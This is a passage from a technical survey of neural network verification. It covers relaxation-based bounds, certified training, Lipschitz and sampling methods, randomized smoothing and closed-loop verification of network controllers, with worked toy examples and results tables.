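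In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) applied duality to the network itself instead of to a relaxation. Their method replaces the equations that connect one layer to the next with penalty terms such as λ·(h − σ(z)), which are added to the quantity being maximized. Here σ is the activation function, and the multiplier λ can be any number. These terms are zero wherever the original equations hold, so the new maximum cannot be lower than the true one. Without the equations, the problem splits into a separate small maximization for each neuron, which has an exact formula for most common activation functions. The program then adjusts the multipliers to lower the bound, and the user can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound.

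For ReLU networks, the best bound this method can reach is the same as that of Ehlers's linear program, but the method also applies to other activation functions and to more varied properties. With 300 seconds per query, it gave nearly tight bounds for sigmoid and tanh image classifiers when pixels could change by up to two grey levels. In another test, an attacker could divide a fixed amount of perturbation between two digit images, and the method bounded the error in the sum of the two recognized digits. Dvijotham and colleagues also obtained the first non-trivial bounds for a CIFAR-10 classifier, although the classifier was poor.

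### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that all these methods share a limit. For a ReLU network, no method that relaxes each activation separately can give tighter bounds than the triangle linear program does when it uses the tightest neuron ranges that such programs can compute. Solving the dual does not help, because it has the same optimum. The approach of Dvijotham and colleagues is also subject to this limit, even though it starts from the exact network.

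If the fast methods were far from this limit, better algorithms could still improve them a great deal. To measure the gap, the team computed the limit by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each method proved robust. The networks all have two hidden layers of 100 neurons but were trained in different ways. The fast bound is Wong and Kolter's, and the complete verifier is MIPVerify with a limit of one hour per image. The last column excludes the images for which MIPVerify found a counterexample.

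| Training | ε | Fast bound | Best triangle bound | Complete verifier | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

On the adversarially trained network, even the best triangle bound failed to verify at least 41% of the images that are robust and correctly classified. It improved on the fast bound by only about ten percentage points and took enormously more computation. On the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, all three verifiers came close to the true value. The looseness of the bounds therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

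A second experiment compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest change an attack needed. On MNIST, the attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times as large for those trained with Wong and Kolter's method. This evidence is weaker because it covers only ten images per dataset and a better attack might have found smaller changes.

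### Ways past the barrier

One cause of the looseness is that the triangles treat a layer's neurons as though their inputs could take any combination of values within their ranges. In the toy network, the inputs a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2 each range over [−2, 2], but they also satisfy |a1| + |a2| ≤ 2. The tightest upper bound on the two ReLUs together that uses this fact is

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (a1 + a2)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

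In 2019, Singh and colleagues' *Beyond the single neuron convex barrier for neural network certification* relaxed small groups of ReLUs jointly. This is hard to scale because a large layer has a huge number of possible groups, and describing a joint relaxation takes more work as the group grows.

*Semidefinite* relaxations connect all the neurons at once. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU that uses a product:

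h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h·(h − z) = 0.

The last equation forces h to equal either 0 or z. The method then treats every product of two variables as a new variable and arranges the products in a matrix. If the entries were the actual products, this matrix would have rank one, which is a non-convex condition. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that convex optimizers can handle.

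The toy network shows the gain. Write s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the two product equations gives

s² + d² = 2·x1·s + 2·x2·d ≤ 2|s| + 2|d|,

which rearranges to (|s| − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2. So s, which is the output y, is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, which is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

Raghunathan and colleagues report that their relaxation is tighter than earlier ones and gives meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without regard to it. But its matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, so it quickly becomes too large for a solver. Salman and colleagues also point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

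*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) passes the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the inequalities can refer to the individual inputs of that sum. In the toy network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) cannot exceed 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1, and h2 likewise cannot exceed 1 − x2. Adding these inequalities gives y ≤ 2. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so the verifier adds only the ones that improve the bound. Even its fast version, which propagates bounds without a solver, outperformed the best possible triangle bound.

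| Relaxation | Upper bound on y in the toy network |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 |
| Triangle for each ReLU | 3 |
| Semidefinite | about 2.41 |
| Each ReLU with its weighted sum | 2 |
| Both ReLUs jointly | 2 |

Salman and colleagues also suggested combining convex relaxations with branch and bound, since each split removes an unstable ReLU and its triangle relaxation. The leading verifiers of 2026 do this. Researchers are also still working on tighter relaxations. For example, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses test networks ranging from a classifier with a single layer of 500 neurons to one with about a million parameters.

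### Training on the bound

Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. To make a network robust, one would like to minimize the worst loss within the permitted perturbation of each example:

minimize Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + Δ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all Δ such that ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss on an example that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training uses a provable upper bound instead. If that bound becomes small, the network is provably robust on the training examples, and a verifier can use the same kind of bound to check new ones.

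Wong and Kolter build the upper bound from their dual calculation. For each wrong class, they compute the smallest possible lead of the correct class, then use these leads in place of the network's scores in the usual loss function. Every step is differentiable, so standard software can calculate how to change the weights to improve the bound.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, an ordinarily trained network classified 98.93% of the test images correctly, but a strong attack reduced this to 18.32%, and the bound certified none of the images. After certified training, the same architecture had a standard accuracy of 98.20%, an accuracy under attack of 95.89% and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. Certified training reduced standard accuracy more on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format, from 90.64% to 78.27%. Certified accuracy there was 65.47%.

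The same calculation can screen inputs once the network is in use. If it proves that no change within ε would alter the network's answer, the input cannot be an adversarial example made by changing a correctly classified image by at most ε. The system flags every other input, including some harmless ones.

Training with this method took five hours on one graphics processor and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The method needs a separate pass for each input pixel and each unstable ReLU to find the range of every neuron. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) replaced most of these passes with estimates from a fixed number of random ones, so the computation grew in proportion to the size of the network rather than the square of its size. Because an estimated bound is not a proof, they computed the exact bound after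 training. They also extended the method to residual networks, whose connections can skip layers, and trained one with 107,496 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10.

DiffAI (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) trains through abstract interpretation instead. It passes a box or a zonotope around each training example through the network, computes the loss for the worst point in the final shape, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used only intervals, the loosest of these bounds. With a suitable loss and carefully scheduled training settings, this approach outperformed more sophisticated methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. It also produced the largest network until then to have a non-trivial guarantee, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet,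 a large photograph collection.

### Why the loosest bound can train best

Verification takes the network as fixed, but training can change it until the bound is tight. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds are often loose on general networks but become tight on networks trained using those bounds.

A variant of the toy network shows how this happens. Let the weight of x2 be w instead of 1, with w between 0 and 1:

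h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2), y = h1 + h2.

The true maximum of y is 2 for every such w. The interval bound is 2 + 2w and the triangle bound is 2 + w. Training to lower either bound therefore reduces w, and the gradient is twice as large for the interval bound. At w = 0, both bounds are exact, so the triangle bound is no longer more precise.

Intervals are also very fast to compute, which leaves time for larger networks and longer training. Gowal and colleagues say that more elaborate bounds often lead to difficult optimization problems. For this reason, Salman and colleagues accept that their barrier need not hold back certified training, although they expect tighter bounds to help.

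Setting w = 0 makes the proof easier, but it also makes the toy network ignore x2. The network would lose any useful information x2 carried, even though the true maximum never required this. Wong and colleagues saw something similar in their real networks, where the bound acted as a strong penalty on the weights and many of the filters shrank to zero.

They tried to recover the unused capacity with a cascade, a series of networks, each handling only the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. This raised certified accuracy but usually lowered standard accuracy.

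### Certified accuracy in 2018 and 2026

The 2026 figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Kaulen trained the networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval bound with the loss on adversarial examples, and verified them with α,β-CROWN. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | ε | Year and network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
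|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2017, Wong and Kolter | 98.20% | 94.18% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2018, Wong and colleagues, large | 98.92% | 96.33% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2018, Wong and colleagues, small | 85.13% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2018, Wong and colleagues, residual | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2018, the same as a cascade | 64.07% | 63.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2026, seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% |
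| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2018, Wong and colleagues, residual | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2018, the same as a cascade | 29.23% | 29.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2026, seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2026, seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2026, wider seven-layer | 41.89% | 28.35% |

Compared with the best cascades of 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by only about 2 percentage points at the smaller radius and 6 at the larger one, while standard accuracy has risen by 19 and 28 points. Some of the gain in certified accuracy may come from verification rather than training, because the 2018 figures use the fast dual bound and the 2026 figures use a complete verifier.

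Later methods recovered much of the accuracy that early ones had lost, at the same radius and without giving up certified accuracy, so robustness did not require all of that loss. Some loss is unavoidable if two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, because their permitted perturbations overlap and no classifier can be right about both throughout the overlap. But this applies only to such pairs, and does not explain why a network should misclassify 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

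The remaining gap at 8/255 comes mostly from the network, not from weak proofs. α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of the queries for the seven-layer network, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy to at most 36.83%. The other correctly classified images have real counterexamples, so only a better network would help. A stronger verifier could help more at 2/255. A wider network had a standard accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28% there, but 14.33% of its queries timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%.

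Recent work tries to reduce the loss of accuracy by having the certified network learn from a teacher, a second network trained to resist attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does this with a seven-layer convolutional network and the perturbation radii in the table, which are still standard. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports gains comparable to those of the best recent algorithms, with some extra computation in training or verification. Its comparison with other recent work omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where networks with a built-in limit on how quickly their outputs can change perform clearly better.

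## Lipschitz bounds, exhaustive search and random sampling

A verifier can prove robustness from a limit on how quickly a network's output can change, without following the input set through the layers. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups built methods on such limits, or on running the network at many chosen or random inputs. These methods mostly treat the network as a function to evaluate, so some worked on photograph classifiers that were far too large for the complete verifiers of the time. But many of their results depend on an unproved assumption or hold only with high probability.

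### How fast an output can change

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

It measures the steepest slope of g, and any larger number gives a valid but weaker bound. For a classifier that puts x₀ in class c, the useful function is the lead over another class j, g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). An adversarial example has to bring one of these leads down to zero, so its distance from x₀ is at least the smallest of the ratios

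g_j(x₀)/L_j,

where L_j is the Lipschitz constant of g_j.

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply one number per layer. If ‖·‖∞ measures distance, that number is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. ReLUs don't increase the bound, because their slope never exceeds 1. In the toy network the number is 2 for both layers, so the product is 4. The output is 0 at the centre of the square, and every point of the square is within 1 of the centre, so y ≤ 4, which is too weak to prove the property y ≤ 2.5. The true constant is 2, which gives y ≤ 2 and proves it. Like the interval bound, the product is too large because it doesn't account for the fact that raising x2 pushes h1 up and h2 down.

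Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the steepest slope near x₀ instead of the steepest slope anywhere. If L_j(R) is the largest slope of g_j within distance R of x₀, no change smaller than

min(R, g_j(x₀)/L_j(R)), taken over the worst class j,

can alter the answer. The verifier tries different values of R and keeps the best result. In the toy network, both ReLUs are inactive everywhere within 0.25 of the point (−0.5, 0), so the local constant there is 0 and the output cannot change at all. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a good classifier is nearly flat inside each class and steep at the borders. A global constant reflects only the borders.

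They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and a smooth version of the ReLU. The radius from the global constant was on average between 13% and 69% of the radius from the local bound, depending on the dataset and the training method. But they worked out the local bound only for one hidden layer. With more layers, the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, so the work grows rapidly.

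### Estimating the constant by sampling

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) avoids this calculation by estimating the local Lipschitz constant from random samples. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image. They compute the slope of g_j at each point by backpropagation and keep the largest slope from each batch.

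The largest of these 500 values is probably still below the true maximum. To correct for this, CLEVER uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 values and takes that upper end as its estimate of L_j. The score is g_j(x₀) divided by this estimate.

The method works on any network that supports backpropagation, including three large ImageNet classifiers. The table compares the average score with the average size of the smallest change that a strong attack found, using Euclidean distance and a randomly chosen wrong class. The last column gives the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score.

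| Network | CLEVER score | Attack | Score too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

The averages look reasonable, but every image in the last column shows that the score is not a guarantee. Weng and colleagues point out that on Inception-v3 the score was usually only slightly too high. A better attack might reveal more failures.

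Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example adds a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, but the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the slope at random points is almost surely zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps brings it within scope, and random points are almost as unlikely to land on a ramp as on a jump. Goodfellow added that numerical rounding in a computer can flatten slopes in the same way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

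Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the staircase when computing slopes, because the staircase's output nearly equals its input. When they did this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, rounding the colours to 3 bits lowered the average score from 0.356 to 0.262, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

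The reply deals with flat regions that the designer knows about, but not with ones that arise by accident. Even without such regions, the score is still an estimate, so *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists CLEVER as having a soundness problem.

### Checking a grid of inputs

A digital image has only finitely many neighbours, so in principle a program could prove robustness by running the network on all of them. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV, a verifier based on this idea. The user chooses a region around an image and a set of manipulations, such as raising or lowering certain pixels by a fixed step. DLV applies the manipulations one after another until the image leaves the region, and checks the network's output after each one.

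When DLV finds no change of class, this proves robustness only if the class also stays the same between neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation minimal if checking its two end points is enough to detect any change of class in between. Steps of one grey level meet this condition for real images, but they create far too many neighbours to check.

DLV therefore searches only part of the region. It varies the inputs or neurons whose values are furthest from their layer's average, and divides them into groups that it searches separately. For example, 40 inputs with two options each have about 10¹² combinations, while eight groups of five have only 8 × 32 = 256 in total. Searching the groups separately assumes that they act independently, so DLV could miss an adversarial example that needs a particular combination of changes across two groups. DLV also moves the search into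 deeper layers, where it uses an SMT solver to choose finer steps.

These shortcuts let DLV run on VGG16, a large photograph classifier, according to *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). But Liu and colleagues point out that DLV is sound only if its search tree is minimal, and Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. Without a minimal tree, a search that finds no adversarial example is a strong test rather than a proof.

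### Using slopes to cover the gaps

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change between two tested points, so it can replace the assumption about minimal steps. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) used one in DeepGO, which computes the range of a network's output.

Suppose that x2 = 0 in the toy network, so that y = 2·ReLU(x1), and that DeepGO uses 3 as an upper bound on the steepness of the slope. It first runs the network at both ends of the range, and gets y = 0 at x1 = −1 and y = 2 at x1 = 1. Lines drawn upwards from these two points towards each other, each with a steepness of 3, meet at x1 = 1/3, where y would be 4. No output can be higher than this peak. DeepGO then runs the network at x1 = 1/3 and gets y = 2/3. Two lower peaks, both at 7/3, replace the first, so three runs prove that y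 ≤ 2.5 when x2 = 0. DeepGO continues until the gap between the highest peak and the highest output found is within a chosen tolerance.

With two inputs, each test of a value for x1 requires a complete search over x2, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, like the number of boxes in ReluVal. If one input takes ten runs, eight take about 10⁸. Adding neurons only makes each run slower, so DeepGO's running time depends mainly on how many inputs vary, unlike that of Reluplex, which depends mainly on the ReLUs.

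The tests suited this strength. On six networks with two inputs and up to 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds. Sherlock took up to 9 minutes 48 seconds, and Reluplex timed out on four of the six. Ruan and colleagues copied the times for the other two tools from an earlier paper, whose experiments ran on a more powerful computer.

They also analysed MNIST classifiers with up to 19 layers, on images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. Eight pixels could take any value while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one picture of a zero, one network's confidence in the right answer stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so no setting of those eight pixels could change its answer. For one picture of a nine, another network's confidence fell as low as 1.8%.

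These guarantees hold if the Lipschitz constant is correct. Multiplying layer norms gives a safe value, but a large constant produces high peaks and so requires many more runs. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues propose using the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points, multiplied by a safety factor. They show that the result still converges to the right answer as the points fill the range. A real search stops after finitely many points, however, and may miss a steeper part, so DeepGO with this shortcut has the same weakness as CLEVER. In the example above, the slope between the two ends is 1, half the true maximum.

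### Randomized smoothing

Random sampling is good for estimating a proportion but poorly suited to finding a maximum. If 100,000 random inputs from a set X all satisfy a property, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.007% of X violates it, whatever the size of the network. But adversarial examples occupy such small pockets that this 0.007% may contain many of them. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the classifier with a new one whose output depends only on proportions.

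*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) adapts a technique for protecting personal data. Differential privacy adds noise to a calculation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible results. The paper's defence, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds noise near the start of the network and averages the class scores over many runs.

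The noise guarantees that a permitted perturbation can change an average score by at most a factor eᵃ and a small extra amount b. The top class therefore stays on top if

top score > e²ᵃ × (second score) + (1 + eᵃ)·b.

The exponent is 2a because the top score may fall by a factor eᵃ while the second rises by the same factor.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, simplified the procedure and proved a much larger radius. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network is most likely to choose after Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, has altered every number in the input. To certify an image, the program goes through four steps:

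1. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer as its candidate.
2. It runs the network on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count it calculates pA, a lower bound on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. No other class can have a probability above pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is more than ½, it returns the candidate with the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). Otherwise it abstains.

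Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The formula can be derived from a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues mention a result, published shortly after theirs, that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the network. A perturbation of size r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each, so the two values cannot meet until r reaches R. Unlike CLEVER, smoothing doesn't need to estimate a Lipschitz constant, because the choice of σ fixes the bound in advance.

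For σ = 0.5, the procedure gives these radii:

| Noisy copies in the top class, of 100,000 | pA | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Even if every copy gets the same answer, the radius is at most 1.91. Raising that limit takes either far more samples or more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize.

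Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from pA and pB alone. With two classes, the worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, where a perturbation just larger than R changes the smoothed answer.

### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing was the only method of the time that could provide certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. All radii in the table are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

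| Method | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.09 | 68.3% | 59% |
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.2 | 57.7% | 40% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

With a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 grey levels, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each. Lecuyer and colleagues used Inception-v3, which has an accuracy of 77.5% without the defence. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50 and certified a sample of 500 images, which took 110 seconds per image.

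The underlying network must recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training data. Otherwise they trained it in the usual way, without the penalties on the weights used in certified training. On CIFAR-10, they compared smoothing with the residual network that Wong and colleagues had trained on a provable bound. With the same small architecture, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer network it had higher certified accuracy at every radius. Training without the weight penalties probably explains these results.

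### What the smoothing guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, which may be as fragile as any other. Each prediction requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority answer, but can make the vote so close that the classifier often abstains.

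The guarantee can also be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% for each certified image in these experiments. On a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten false guarantees would be unsurprising. The guarantee is still much stronger than CLEVER's score, because its error rate has a proven limit that requires no assumptions about the network.

Finally, the radius is Euclidean, and it becomes much smaller when converted to the ‖·‖∞ distance common in this field. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input numbers, so changing each by ε gives a Euclidean distance of ε·√150,528, or about 388ε. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only up to ε ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one grey level. PixelDP's mathematics covers ‖·‖∞ directly, but Lecuyer and colleagues found that a practical defence would need tighter bounds.

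### Later developments

Smoothing required training a new network on noisy images, which was a practical obstacle. Denoised smoothing avoids this by denoising the noisy copies before an existing classifier processes them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) instead adapts existing models to the noise by fine-tuning a small share of their parameters. The paper still describes smoothing as the state of the art for certifying images against Euclidean perturbations.

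For ‖·‖∞ perturbations and for properties other than robustness, deterministic proofs such as those α,β-CROWN produces remain the main approach. Lipschitz constants are still useful mainly as limits that designers build into networks, including the networks mentioned earlier that do well on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Two overviews, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still cover CLEVER, but as a way to estimate the constant rather than prove a bound on it.

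## Verifying a controller together with the system it controls

The methods described so far prove properties of a single run of a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. To show that a vehicle stays safe, a verifier has to track the network and the physical system it controls, called the plant, together over time.

### What a proof about the network leaves open

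A very simple plant shows the gap. Its state is one number x, which should stay near zero. At each step the controller reads x and outputs a correction u, and the plant moves to

x′ = x + u.

An engineer might require u to be negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative, so that it always points towards zero. Networks that compute u = −0.5x and u = −3x both have this property. The first halves the distance to zero at every step. The second overshoots from x to −2x, which doubles the distance at every step, so the state soon leaves any safe region.

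For some tasks, good control can't be defined by a condition on a single output. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) includes a test problem called Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right within 50 seconds. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

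The aircraft networks have the same gap. When researchers analysed an early version together with the moving aircraft, they found it was unsafe.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, state the full problem in general form. The plant has a state x(t), which changes according to a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u). Sensors turn the state into measurements y = g(x). The network h reads the measurements every T seconds, and its output stays constant until the next reading:

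u(t) = h(y(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k + 1)T.

The closed-loop reachability problem is to determine whether every state the plant can reach from a given set of starting states satisfies a safety condition. Designers often also want the plant to reach a goal. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine the two by requiring every run to enter a goal set before a deadline and never to enter an unsafe set.

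### How errors accumulate

Two ReLUs are enough to build the good controller from the example:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) = −0.5x.

If x starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the true set of states halves in width at each step, so after five steps |x| is at most 1/32, or about 0.03.

The obvious way to verify this loop is to chain two existing tools. A network verifier computes the range of u from the range of x, and a second tool adds the two ranges to get the next state. At the first step, intervals give u ∈ [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact. Adding this to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5], although the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed range then grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step:

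| Step | True limit on \|x\| | Ranges of x and u added separately | Linear bounds that keep x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 | 0.24 |

The error comes from losing the information that u is negative whenever x is positive. A more precise network verifier would not help, because the computed range of u is already the tightest possible for the given range of x. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warn in their benchmark paper that simply combining a network verifier with a tool for differential equations causes severe overestimation of this kind.

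The last column shows the remedy. For x in [−r, r], the backward calculation of Fast-Lin bounds u by formulas in x instead of by numbers:

−0.5x − r/4 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + r/4.

Adding x to all three parts gives a next state between 0.5x − r/4 and 0.5x + r/4, so |x′| is at most 0.75r. This bound is loose, but it now shrinks at each step. Splitting the range at x = 0 would make the bound exact, because both ReLUs are stable on each half.

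With several state variables, the shape of the set matters too. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45° at each step, and the possible starting states form an upright square centred on zero. After eight steps, every state is back where it began. A verifier that encloses the rotated square in a new upright square at each step makes the sides √2 times longer each time, so after eight steps they are 16 times too long.

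### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) extended Sherlock, which originally computed only output ranges, to closed loops. Around the current set of states, the new version replaces the network with a polynomial p and a proven limit e on its error:

p(x) − e ≤ h(x) ≤ p(x) + e.

A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an error interval. Flow*, an established tool for differential equations, uses Taylor models to describe how the plant's state evolves, so it can insert the controller's polynomial directly and preserve the dependence of u on x.

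Whether the errors matter depends on the loop. With p(x) = −0.5x, the example becomes x′ = 0.5x ± e. Each step halves the errors from earlier steps, so their total never exceeds 2e. If the loop doubled its state at each step instead, the errors could add up to 31e after five steps.

ReachNN, another tool from 2019, obtains its polynomial from a formula. For a function h on the interval [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is the sum, over k from 0 to d, of

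h(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. The formula uses only the network's outputs at evenly spaced points, so it works with any activation function. For example, the degree-2 polynomial for a ReLU on [−1, 1] uses the outputs 0, 0 and 1 at the points −1, 0 and 1, and equals (x + 1)²/4. It is never more than 0.25 from the ReLU.

For a whole network, the error limit must be computed without knowing the function's shape. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, the error of a degree-d polynomial on an interval of width w is at most L·w/(2√d). For the ReLU this limit is 0.71, almost three times the true error, and halving it requires a polynomial of four times the degree. With n inputs, the formula also uses (d + 1)ⁿ outputs from the network. The approach therefore suits controllers that read a few physical quantities rather than camera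 images.

### Verisig: turning the network into a differential equation

Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues, handles sigmoid and tanh networks by making the controller look like part of the plant. The sigmoid satisfies the equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If z is a neuron's input, the function s(t) = σ(z·t) therefore follows the differential equation

ds/dt = z·s·(1 − s), with s(0) = ½,

and at t = 1 it equals σ(z), the neuron's output. For z = 2, for instance, s rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. Every neuron in a layer becomes one variable of this kind, and every layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system, a system that combines continuous change with jumps between discrete modes. Verisig joins this hybrid system to the one that describes the plant and gives the result to Flow*. Controller and plant are then a single problem, so the link between x and u survives.

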